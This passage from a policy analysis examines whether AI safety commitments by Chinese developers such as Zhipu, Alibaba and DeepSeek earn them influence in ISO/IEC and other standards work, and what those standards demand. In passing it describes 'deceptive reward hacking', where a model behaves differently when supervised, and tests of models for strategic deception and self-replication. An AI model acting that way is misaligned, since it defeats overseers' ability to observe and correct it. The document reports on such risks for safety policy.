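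The evidence is good that the newer developers have no leading role in standards work, but it doesn't establish that they have no role at all. SESEC named only some of the employers of the more than 30 people at the symposium. Some of the newer developers may well belong to the mirror committee or help draft national standards, and a junior expert from Zhipu could sit in an SC 42 working group without appearing in any of these accounts.

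A young company racing to release its next model may keep its senior engineers off standards committees because the work takes years. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a figure of more than $300,000 a year for one standards engineer, which is a minor expense for a well-funded developer. Finding someone who understands both frontier models and ISO procedure is probably harder.

These companies can also gain influence without going through a standards committee. DeepSeek lets others download and adapt its models, and if enough developers build on them, its formats and methods can become common practice, which economists call a de facto standard. Zhu and colleagues describe Chinese government support for this approach of building standards around open-source software. In 2025 they thought weaknesses in basic research still limited Chinese companies' ability to set such standards outside specific applications.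 That judgement may already be out of date, given how quickly Chinese models have spread.

Domestic rules could draw the newer developers into standards work. The mirror committee is writing nine guidance documents on AI agents, and experts there told SESEC that some could become voluntary or even mandatory national standards. Developers that sell agents in China would then have good reason to join the drafting. They might go on to join international work on agents, since they would want foreign rules to resemble the Chinese ones they had already adapted to.

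TS 25568 offers a weaker incentive. Jia Yijun, an expert at CESI, told 人民日报海外版 that Chinese companies developing large models could cite it directly in their research, content review, testing and compliance work. In December 2025, the Alibaba Cloud expert drafting the parallel Chinese standard had been much less optimistic about applying TS 25568's technical details in China. If the Alibaba Cloud expert was right, a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home would gain little from shaping the international text.

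### What this does to a reward aimed at developers

Most companies that want influence over standards already have it, and those without it have shown little sign of wanting it. Under the earlier inequality, a commitment is worth making only if (*p* − *q*) × *v* is greater than *c*. For Alibaba, *q* is high because the company gained its role in TS 25568 through SAC's nomination and its own drafting. For DeepSeek, *q* is low, but *v* appears to be low too.

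To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a drafting role is worth $1 million to Alibaba and a safety commitment would raise its chance of getting one from 80 to 85 per cent. The commitment then brings an expected gain of $50,000. A newer developer might see its chance rise from 5 to 35 per cent. If it values the role at only $100,000, its expected gain is $30,000, less than the cost of employing a standards engineer for two months. Neither sum would pay for serious testing of a frontier model or for delaying its release.

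The figures would change if foreign customers began to insist on standards that the newer developers found hard to meet. Such a developer might value a drafting role far more, and because it would start with little influence, an offer could make a real difference. This is the most favourable case for trading influence for safety commitments, but it depends on demand from foreign buyers or regulators, which the standards committees do not control.

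Advocates could also offer training, an experienced colleague from another delegation, or help presenting test methods to a working group. A young developer with no standards staff may find these more useful than support in a ballot. Foreign bodies can provide some of this help directly, and could make it conditional on a safety commitment.

Alibaba is a partial exception to the division between developers and standards writers, since it trains the widely used Qwen models and takes part in SC 42 and the IETF. Huawei, SenseTime, iFlytek and Xiaomi also train their own models. An offer of influence would therefore reach some companies whose safety practices matter, but these companies already have delegates, subsidies or experience in the committees, so they have the least reason to make safety commitments in exchange for more influence.

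The clearest demand for more influence comes from SAMR, SAC and CESI. They want convenorships and international projects, and officials report the totals at press conferences. A foreign delegation could offer to support a Chinese convenor, but none of the three bodies trains a frontier model, so they would have to press developers to make the safety commitments. SAC's main means of doing that in SC 42 is its power to nominate experts, which has little effect on a company that isn't seeking a nomination.

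## Whether safety commitments earn credibility in standards work

A safety commitment helps a developer get a drafting role only if the people who award the role think better of companies that make such commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance, which organised the largest set of Chinese commitments, calls them "key to earning the trust of the global community". But a standards committee is a small, specialised part of that community, and its delegates may judge colleagues by other things.

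### What Chinese developers have promised

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of promises about their most advanced models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. Each signatory promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to withhold the model if no safeguard could keep the risks below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to contribute to international standards on AI risk.

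Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and he does not assume that those companies were absent for lack of interest. Two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, when MLex (2025) reported that the British government had added them to the list.

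By then both had also signed a Chinese text. The AI Industry Alliance is a consortium that the industry ministry guides, and CAICT, the ministry's research institute, announced its commitments in December 2024. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) names 17 first signatories:

- model developers and internet companies: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Ant Group, ByteDance's cloud arm Volcano Engine, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
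- other AI and technology companies: Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and the security company 360
- telecommunications operators: China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

The Chinese companies promised to appoint a safety team with a named leader, test models with simulated attacks before each release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and study frontier risks. Singer found that some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text. The main difference is that the Chinese companies set their own "realistic safety risk baselines" and do not promise to withhold a model that exceeds them. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show support for the industry.

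In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutes that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, released a revised version of the commitments. It added a seventh, on international cooperation, under which companies take part in global dialogues and share best practice. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports five new signatories: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. That makes 22, if none of the first 17 left. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek as absent from this second round. The two accounts could both be right if the original companies did not have to sign again.

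Neither Chinese version mentions standards. The English and Chinese versions of the revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), also differ on whose trust the companies hope to earn. The English version refers to the trust of the international community, while the Chinese version beside it refers only to 社会信任, the trust of society. The drafters seem to have kept the appeal to international trust for foreign readers.

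A narrower pledge followed in July 2026, on how AI agents handle personal information, according to a weekly digest of Chinese technology news.

### What they have published as proof

A commitment can impress a delegate only if there is some reason to think the company keeps it. Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 2026. The index found that Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework. Only Zhipu had promised one, since the other two never signed the Seoul text. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud received a D-minus overall and DeepSeek an F. The reviewers thought all three companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulations rather than independent leadership on safety.

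Sources disagree on whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table from late 2025, lists the framework as published and its implementation as in progress. The 2026 index contradicts this, as does the study of frontier safety policies, which found none from the three Chinese signatories. The table probably counted a document that other reviewers did not accept as a framework.

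Zhipu has still disclosed more than its Chinese peers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited it with sharing more about how it assesses risk, and in 2026 it answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* also pointed to the stock-market filings of Zhipu and MiniMax as a new source on the two companies' safety claims.

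CAICT has published summaries of 43 common practices that signatories use to carry out the Chinese commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries rather generic, with little detail on any one company. CAICT planned further disclosure and tests to verify what companies do, which would give delegates firmer evidence.

Western developers have a mixed record too. The 2026 index gave an F to xAI and to the French developer Mistral, which came last, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached their red lines. A delegate who marked down Chinese nominees for their employers' broken promises would have to do the same to many American nominees.

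Signing is also weak evidence of how a developer behaves. Moonshot AI has signed neither the Seoul text nor the Chinese one, yet the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for October 2026 include curbs on cyber offence by Kimi, Moonshot's model. The previous month's headlines included the staged release of GLM-5.3, a Zhipu model. A foreign engineer judging how careful a developer is would probably learn more from such releases than from a list of signatories.

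### Which came first, the promise or the role

If commitments earned influence, companies would tend to sign first and gain standards roles afterwards. The table compares these dates for ten companies. "None identified" means the public records described so far show no leading role, though a company may still have engineers in the working groups.

| Company | Commitments signed | Standards roles | Order |
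|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Chinese, December 2024 | SC 42: SAC nominated its employee to lead TS 25568 in April 2024, and the ballot opened that October | Nomination first |
| China Telecom | Chinese, December 2024, through its AI subsidiary | ITU: led seven proposals for the October 2024 assembly; leads a project on detecting fake video | Proposals first |
| SenseTime | Chinese, December 2024 | IEEE: led or helped to lead several projects by 2025 | Unclear |
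| Huawei | Chinese, December 2024 | SC 42: reported on the committee at CESI's symposium in April 2026 | Unclear |
| WeBank | None | IEEE: led the guide to federated learning, authorised in December 2018 | Role without a commitment |
| Zhipu | Seoul, May 2024; Chinese, December 2024 | None identified | Commitment only |
| MiniMax | Chinese, December 2024; Seoul, February 2025 | None identified | Commitment only |
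| 01.AI | Chinese, December 2024; Seoul, February 2025 | None identified | Commitment only |
| DeepSeek | Chinese, December 2024 | None identified | Commitment only |
| Moonshot AI | None | None identified | Neither |

No company in the table clearly signed first and led a standard later. Alibaba's dates are the most precise, and its safety commitment cannot explain a nomination that SAC made eight months earlier. However, the ballot stayed open until 22 January 2025, so a delegation that voted late could have known about the commitment, though not from the form, which ISO/IEC had circulated before the commitment existed. SC 42 also accepted the project even though Alibaba had been absent from the Seoul list since May.

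Standards work outside the three bodies also came before the safety commitments. In April 2024, Ant Group, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent joined OpenAI and Meta in preparing two documents on generative AI, one of them a method for testing the security of large language models. TechNode reports that the companies presented them at a United Nations science and technology conference. The four Chinese companies signed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments eight months later.

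These dates show that a Chinese company can get a leading role without a safety commitment, but not that a commitment is useless. Zhipu has gone two and a half years since the Seoul summit without an identified role, but there is no sign that it asked for one and was refused.

The numbers are also too small for a comparison. Three of the eight signatories in the table have led standards projects, compared with one of the two companies that signed nothing. If Moonshot had led a single project, both non-signatories would have a role, and without WeBank's guide neither would. The table probably also omits some roles, because SC 42's resolutions list Chinese editors without their employers, and those editors could work for any of these companies.

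The main difficulty, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the same companies tend to take part in both safety commitments and standards work. Of the nine companies that SESEC named at CESI's 2026 symposium, all but Xiaomi and Hisense had signed the Chinese commitments. CESI and CAICT both belong to the industry ministry, so large companies with good connections there are likely to be invited to both activities.

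Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* reports that the ministry's own AI standards committee first met on 27 December 2024, the same month as the commitments. If signatories did more standards work in 2025, the new committee might be the reason. A better test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, using lists of registered experts from before and after December 2024.

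### How credibility could pass from a commitment to a committee

Even without a pattern in the dates, a commitment could produce something that helps a company's engineers in a working group. This might happen in at least four ways, and the evidence for each is uneven.

People who write a standard on AI risk need to know which tests work, and a developer could show them by testing its models and publishing results that drafts can cite. Most of the published Chinese results come from institutes. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, along with a report on tests of 18 leading models for signs of dangers such as help with biological weapons, strategic deception and self-replication. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, which makes the work easier for foreign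 engineers to check.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the second version of CAICT's safety benchmark, released in February 2026, pays much more attention to frontier risks than the first. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies can register for CAICT's assessments. If CAICT published the results by company, a developer could cite its own in a standards committee.

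At present, though, the institutes would get most of the credit. A CAICT engineer could propose the benchmark in the ITU, where CAICT already leads many projects, even if no developer had made a safety commitment. The results may also reflect poorly on the signatories. A Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Proposers also don't have to cite tests. The form for TS 25568 lists 16 ISO and IEC documents and how the new guidance relates to each, but no company's test results.

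The Chinese commitments require a safety team, and its members could go to standards meetings as experts. Safety specialists already hold posts in China's domestic standards work. Concordia AI reports that Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and that Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. CnAISDA lists both men among its leaders.

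The people in these posts came from institutes with a record of evaluating models, so their posts are better evidence for the value of expertise than for the value of promises. Company staff could still follow them. ByteDance had a new safety department by October 2026, according to Concordia AI, and its cloud arm has signed the safety commitments. Sending one of its staff to SC 42 would be a more useful signal to delegates than the signature, though SAC would have to nominate that person.

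ISO and IEC committees can give outside organisations formal liaison status, which lets them contribute to drafts but not vote. The proposal form for TS 25568 lists no safety organisation in its field for relevant international organisations to involve as liaisons. CnAISDA would be an obvious Chinese candidate, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main function was to represent China abroad and that it showed few signs of testing models itself. In 2025 it also had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers. It might not count as international either, since it is a coalition of Chinese institutes.

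Other links between safety commitments and standards work are looser. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reports that CAICT launched a safety initiative for open-source models in July 2025 with the British Standards Institution (BSI), Ant Group and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. BSI votes for the United Kingdom in SC 42, where it had objected to a Chinese nominee nine months earlier. If British delegates have since become more willing to support nominees from Ant or other participants, that would be some of the first direct evidence for the exchange view.

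Delegates who meet regularly and find each other reliable may be willing to support each other's projects. In July 2026 the chair of Europe's joint AI standards committee, Sebastian Hallensleben, met staff from CESI and the Chinese mirror committee in Shanghai. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), they discussed regulation, testing and methods, and the talks built on earlier exchanges and supported wider efforts to foster trust. The account does not mention any company's safety commitments.

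The clearest foreign recognition of the commitments comes from safety researchers. China Daily reported that the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of AI risks, highlighted the promises of the 17 Chinese companies. CAICT claims that foreign participants at the 2025 conference in Shanghai highly praised the commitments, but it organised them and is hardly neutral. Few of these researchers are likely to vote in SC 42, so their good opinion would matter there only if it reached the national bodies that do.

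Suspicion of a company can also outweigh its safety commitments. The 2026 index notes American allegations that leading Chinese companies have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu deny. A promise to test models before release is unlikely to reassure an American delegate who believes the allegations.

### What delegates see when they choose a leader

The main objection to the view that safety commitments earn influence is that delegates judge people by their drafts, attendance and technical skill, so they do not see a pledge signed by a company's executives. The rules support this objection because they do not cover an employer's conduct. American regulators have also observed that delegates often do not know who other participants work for.

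Research on who holds the posts is consistent with the objection. The United States Studies Centre's findings on China's rise and Europe's surplus of posts suggest that capacity and a long history in the committees both matter. But the study compared countries and did not measure companies' safety commitments, so it could not have detected a small effect from them.

SC 42's many reappointments at Versailles suggest that committees tend to keep people who are already doing the work. Both this pattern and Sheehan and Feldgoise's account of how committees treat good and weak submissions leave little room for an employer's promises to matter. A developer would probably have a better chance of gaining a role by hiring an engineer who writes clear drafts and attends every meeting than by signing another safety commitment.

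Still, the objection is too strong if it implies that only what happens in meetings counts. National bodies decide their votes at home, where officials and other companies may know a great deal about Alibaba or DeepSeek. Convenors also need a good reputation in their sector. Delegates could learn of a commitment in these ways, particularly if a company's own safety staff presented its test results to the working group. But the testing would then be what impressed them, and a developer could do that without signing a commitment.

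All this means that *p* in the earlier inequality, the chance of gaining influence with a commitment, is barely higher than *q*, the chance without one. A developer could value a drafting role highly and still have little reason to make a burdensome commitment to get it.

A commitment may matter more when a company breaks it than when it keeps it. If SAC ever nominated a Zhipu engineer to lead a project, another national body could easily cite the company's missing framework as a reason to vote against the nomination. It could not make that complaint about Alibaba, which never promised to publish a framework. A developer thinking only of its position in the committees would therefore be safer making the vaguer Chinese commitments than the Seoul ones, and safest making none.

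## What AI standards ask of a developer's safety practice

Giving Chinese developers more influence over AI standards improves safety only if the standards, or the commitments they make to gain it, change how developers test and release models. Most AI standards published so far concern how a company organises itself. A developer could follow all of those standards without testing whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

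### Requirements and guidance

In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An auditor can fail a company for missing a requirement but not for ignoring a recommendation. Of the five documents with the most bearing on safety, only ISO/IEC 42001 has an established certification practice.

| Document | Status | Kind of text | What a developer does to follow it |
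|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Requirements | Runs a management system for its AI work |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published 2023 | Guidance | Works through a process for finding and reducing AI risks |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published 2024, Chinese-led | Framework of principles and approaches | Designs systems so that someone can take control of them |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | In draft, Chinese-led | Guidance | Considers a list of generative AI risks and who should deal with them |
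| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Proposed by Singapore, April 2026 | Test methods | Would run benchmarks and simulated attacks in a common way |

### Management systems and risk processes

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibility for it and define which risks it finds acceptable. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, then choose controls for them. An annex lists reference controls on subjects such as data, testing and information for users, and the company must justify leaving any out. It must also audit itself, and senior managers must review the results.

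None of this determines how safe the product has to be, because the company sets its own criteria. Two developers could make opposite decisions about releasing a model that writes working malware and both conform, as long as each had assessed the risk and documented its decision. According to the ISO/IEC ballot form, the proposers of TS 25568 also told SC 42's members that 42001 has no controls specific to generative AI.

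ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, the general guide to risk management, to AI. The developer identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious it would be, compares the result with its risk criteria, and reduces the risk if necessary. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in more detail and compares such standards with the safety frameworks of five Western developers.

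The guidance places final responsibility with top management. Developers should decide how to measure likelihood and consequences, keep those measurements consistent, and consider how risks might combine. They should also review public information about comparable systems and use more than one method of analysis.

A developer that did all this carefully would probably learn a good deal about its models. But 23894 provides a procedure for finding risks without listing specific dangers that the developer must examine, so a company could complete it without ever considering biological weapons. A related criticism in the form for TS 25568 is that 23894 lacks risk sources for generative AI and specific factors for judging likelihood.

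### Taking control of a running system

The Chinese-led TS 8200 is about controllability, meaning whether a person or another system can intervene in an automated AI system and take it over. It covers how an operator can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, what resources the transfer takes, and how to handle uncertainty during it. It also covers how to test each of these.

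When a vehicle hands control back to its driver, the driver needs to know what the vehicle is doing and have enough time to react, and the designer has to check that both conditions hold. A developer of AI agents faces a similar problem when an agent starts to act outside its task.

This safety content is substantive, and Chinese experts led the work on it, but it has little to do with the decisions that frontier commitments are meant to govern. A developer can make an agent easy to interrupt and still have no rule for deciding whether to train the underlying model further or release it.

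### Generative AI risks

TS 25568 is closer to the subject of the Seoul commitments. Its ballot form lists malware and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as examples of what malicious users could obtain without specialised training.

An early draft from ISO/IEC turns such concerns into eight objectives for developers and users of generative AI:

- human autonomy
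- no catastrophic threat from generated knowledge
- no large-scale incitement or deception
- accuracy
- privacy and copyright
- transparency and accountability
- fairness
- security

Under human autonomy, the drafters include "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model learns to earn higher rewards by behaving differently when people are supervising it. They list reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to shape a model's behaviour, as a new source of this risk. So a project that began as a Chinese proposal already covers some of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. The accuracy objective says that output should align with "mainstream social values", wording that other delegations may find harder to accept.

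The draft is much weaker on what a developer should do. One requirement is that generated knowledge "shall fully consider" its influence on the safety and stability of society. An auditor could not test that, and a developer could claim to have met it after a single meeting. The clauses on estimating consequences and likelihood, treating risks and choosing controls had headings but no text. The committee draft of May 2026 presumably fills in these clauses, which will determine how much the document requires in practice.

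The draft also gives developers of foundation models shared responsibility for risks from training, including the manipulation of rewards, and assigns responsibility for malicious use to the provider of the AI system and to regulators. The drafters argue that malicious users are difficult to manage at the level of the model, and that making any single party accountable for them would be unreasonable.

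That division is sensible for a chatbot, since the company running the service can see suspicious accounts and block them. It works badly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once DeepSeek publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), every user can become a provider, and DeepSeek can no longer prevent misuse. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer has to judge that risk before release.

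The proposers expected TS 25568 to create business for auditors. According to the form, smaller companies could sell assessments of whether generative AI systems conform to standards and regulations. Guidance that contains no requirements can therefore still create some commercial pressure if customers start asking for such assessments.

### Common test methods

Singapore announced its proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 on 20 April 2026, at the start of an SC 42 plenary it hosted. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including China and the United States, attended the meeting. The proposal covers benchmarking, which scores models on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It builds on AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and on the authority's testing frameworks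 for large language model applications.

MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026) reports that the proposed standard is meant to make test results reproducible and comparable. Tests done under existing safety commitments are hard to compare. If Alibaba and Zhipu both promised to test their models with simulated attacks, for example, outsiders would currently struggle to tell which had tested more thoroughly. A common method would make the comparison easier if the companies published their results.

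A standard on methods would still not determine which dangers a developer has to test for, or which results should prevent a release. It may also take years, because a project that SC 42 accepted in 2026 could use its full 36 months and not reach the approval stage until about 2029.

In the United States, NIST has similarly been preparing a draft standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies support, responded with *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Developers with their own test methods have an interest in how NIST words the draft.

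### Comparison with a frontier safety commitment

The Seoul signatories promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. When the Frontier Model Forum began a series of technical reports on these frameworks, it counted 12 major developers that had published one. Ziosi and colleagues examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta as they stood in 2025. Their study mostly leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, so the entries on that standard below are based on its text.

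| Item | Frontier frameworks in 2025 | International AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous capability, for example in biology or cyberattacks, that trigger extra safeguards | None; 42001 and 23894 leave developers to set their own risk criteria |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Model evaluations, sometimes with an early check that triggers a deeper one | No required tests; the early draft of TS 25568 names some dangers, and 42119-8 would cover methods |
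| Conditions for halting | Meta's options include stopping development and not releasing the model | None; TS 8200 covers intervening in a running system |
| Protection of model weights | Anthropic ties security measures to capability levels | TS 25568's early draft lists "lack of protection of model" as a risk source, without detail |
| Incident reporting | Microsoft and Anthropic describe internal procedures | Not explicit in 23894; a reference control in 42001 covers telling users about incidents |

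Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives a beginner useful help in growing a dangerous pathogen. Under a framework like Meta's, the developer would compare the finding with a threshold it had published in advance and tied to a decision about development or release. Under 42001, the developer would assess the risk against criteria that may exist only in internal documents. If those criteria allowed release with a filter on biological questions, it could release the model and pass its next audit.

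ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 is based, lets organisations remove the source of a risk, which a developer could do by abandoning a model. But the guidance also lets them take no further action or do more analysis, and does not link any of these choices to a particular finding.

Protecting weights matters because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The form for TS 25568 refers drafters to separate work on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090. For a developer that releases its weights openly, this protection ends on the day of release, so the decision to publish matters more than any security standard.

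Ziosi and colleagues consider incident reporting a key part of managing frontier AI risk, and found it missing from ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and a general ISO/IEC guide on safety. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the US agency's plans to update its main guidance on responding to incidents and to study AI-specific reporting. One planned document would offer voluntary principles for cases in which highly capable agents go beyond their assigned task during training or testing. Chinese developers could adopt these principles as easily as American ones, but neither would be required to.

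Risk management standards also rarely provide for third-party model evaluation, which some developers' frameworks include and Ziosi and colleagues regard as crucial.

Frontier frameworks also have weaknesses that standards could help to correct. Risk managers usually define risk by the severity and probability of harm. The aviation industry, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A regulator can compare both an engine and a control system against that limit.

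Most frontier thresholds describe a dangerous capability and give no such figure. A developer might promise extra safeguards for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, without estimating how many people would try or how much the model would raise their chance of success. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether thresholds for different dangers, or the levels within one framework, represent similar amounts of risk. They also found that developers rarely justify their thresholds or explain how test results translate into real-world harm. They propose combining the specific triggers in the frameworks with the more systematic process in the standards.

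A number for the risk of AI misuse would be much harder to justify than the aviation figure, because engineers have decades of data on aircraft failures and nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks. A precise estimate could give false confidence, but a rough range, with the reasoning behind it, would show whether two developers were accepting similar levels of risk.

Most Chinese signatories promised less, so their commitments are closer to the standards. A company could cover everything in the Chinese commitments with a 42001 management system. Zhipu, which signed at Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, also agreed to set risk thresholds and withhold any model they could not keep below them. If one of them offered a 42001 certificate in place of its framework, it would be promising to follow a procedure instead of promising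 to keep risks below its thresholds.

### The American frontier AI project

American standards developers opened a project in June 2026 that could fill part of this gap. Its working title is INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. INCITS is the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, which ANSI accredits. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and their risks to public safety and security, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The framework is meant to cover every stage of risk management.

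The announcement invites people from industry, government, academia and civil society to contact INCITS, and sets no nationality requirement. INCITS might still not admit a Chinese developer to the work. American export rules would probably not be the main obstacle, since the 2024 rule lets engineers share most low-sensitivity technology in standards bodies. Membership rules and other participants' wariness could matter more.

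Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project in the announcement. The companies behind the Forum have written frontier frameworks, so they can bring experience that most SC 42 delegates lack. They also have a reason to prefer a standard that describes what they already do. If American developers write their current thresholds into the standard, a Chinese company that later adopts it would have to change its practices more than they would.

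The project's leaders seem to want to build on existing risk management. At ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July, participants agreed that frontier AI raises new questions but that risk assessment is a well-established practice (ANSI, 2026). ANSI also told readers of its Chinese newsletter that frontier risk assessment rests on decades of existing work (ANSI, 2026), so Chinese organisations can follow the American discussion even if they have no seat in it.

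The June announcement does not mention ISO, but American standards developers must declare any plan to submit a document to ISO or JTC 1 when they register the project with ANSI. ASA Standards, another American standards developer, uses a registration form that includes a question about this. The notice for INCITS 594 should therefore show whether the document is intended for submission to either body.

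Submitting the project to SC 42 would be a natural next step, because INCITS's AI committee also prepares American positions for that body. ANSI would then need two-thirds of the votes counted, and China could comment and vote. If the project remains an American national standard, Chinese developers could still read and follow it, but Chinese delegates would have no formal say in its thresholds.

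### How international text enters Chinese standards

National bodies can adopt an international standard unchanged, adopt it with limited, declared modifications, or borrow from it without claiming equivalence. China adopted ISO 31000 unchanged as GB/T 24353-2022 (GB/T is the prefix for voluntary national standards). By July 2025 the mirror committee had also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management system standard, so a Chinese company can meet its requirements by following a national standard.

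GB/T 46347, the risk management standard that China published on 5 October 2025, belongs to the last group. Its drafters took the description of the risk process from ISO/IEC 23894, but SESEC describes the Chinese standard as neither an adoption nor a modification of the international one. The drafters also drew on GB/T 24353 and on TC260's AI safety governance framework.

| | ISO/IEC 23894 | GB/T 46347-2025 |
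|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps an organisation manage AI risk | Assesses how well an organisation manages AI risk |
| Structure | Principles, framework and process | Six domains: planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review |
| Result | None | A score and a grade, from "Initial" to "Optimization" |
| Status | Guidance | Voluntary national standard |

China's GB/T 46347 is therefore more demanding than ISO/IEC 23894 in one respect, because an assessor can give a company a low grade on practices that ISO/IEC 23894 only recommends.

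A grade applies to the organisation and does not measure how dangerous any particular model is. The core risk sources SESEC lists are algorithmic discrimination, biased data, breaches of privacy, misuse of deepfakes and information cocoons, in which people see only content that matches their existing views. The list does not include weapons or loss of control. TC260's framework covers both, so assessors may consider them too, but a developer could probably earn a good grade by handling the listed problems competently.

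SESEC sees a benefit for European companies, which could build one risk process for both markets because European standards bodies have also adopted 23894. The same should hold for a Chinese developer selling in Europe. But the shared process covers only part of either market's requirements, and a developer would still need to meet the AI Act's requirements for individual products.

Chinese drafters have been less willing to borrow technical detail. Alibaba Cloud, for example, plans to rewrite TS 25568's specifications for the parallel national standard. According to SESEC, that proposal dominated the trustworthy AI working group's meeting in December 2025, and most Chinese experts there responded very favourably. Many wanted to publish the national standard before the international document was finished, to give China an early regulatory framework and a first-mover advantage.

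Their enthusiasm suggests that the international project has helped Chinese practice in one way, by giving domestic drafters a structure and a list of risks to work from. It is unclear whether the national text will keep the passages on weapons knowledge and deceptive models. The drafters expect to make the most changes to the specifications, which will determine what a developer has to test.

Chinese companies that train large models face more immediate demands from another national series, GB/T 45288, which the mirror committee's model group worked on extensively. Its first three parts came out on 29 December 2025 and cover general requirements, evaluation methods, and the maturity of model services. CESI presents them as China's first national framework for evaluating large models. Siemens was the only foreign company to help draft the first two parts. Further parts on computer vision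 and multimodal models are in preparation, so a developer's test team will probably spend more time on this series than on anything from SC 42.

Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are leading a national standard, the Enterprise Intelligence Maturity Assessment Model, that grades companies in areas such as strategy, resources and efficiency. According to SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026), the model extends 42001. A management standard partly meant to control AI risk has thus become a basis for measuring how successfully companies deploy AI.

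In this small sample, general procedures enter Chinese standards more easily than detailed specifications. This gives less reason to expect that a Chinese editor in SC 42 will bring strict safety rules into Chinese standards, because the detailed parts of a standard are the most likely to change a developer's behaviour and also the parts Chinese drafters are most likely to rewrite.

At the Shanghai forum in July 2026, CESI, Huawei, Baidu and other organisations released an international version of their QiuSuo benchmark suite, which covers large models, agents, robots and computing power. They want other countries to recognise its results, so if Singapore's test standard goes ahead, Chinese delegates will have a reason to make sure QiuSuo's methods fit it.

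### Certificates and conduct

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be the most direct evidence that a Chinese developer had adopted an international standard. Outside certification bodies, not ISO, audit the management system and issue the certificate. It covers only the scope the company chooses, which might be a single product or department. A cloud company could obtain one for its customer-service assistant without the audit covering the team that trains its largest models.

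The public records described so far do not identify any Chinese model developer's certificate or its scope. Some large cloud companies have probably obtained one, since their foreign customers may ask for it. A foreign delegate would need to check a certificate's scope before treating it as evidence about frontier models.

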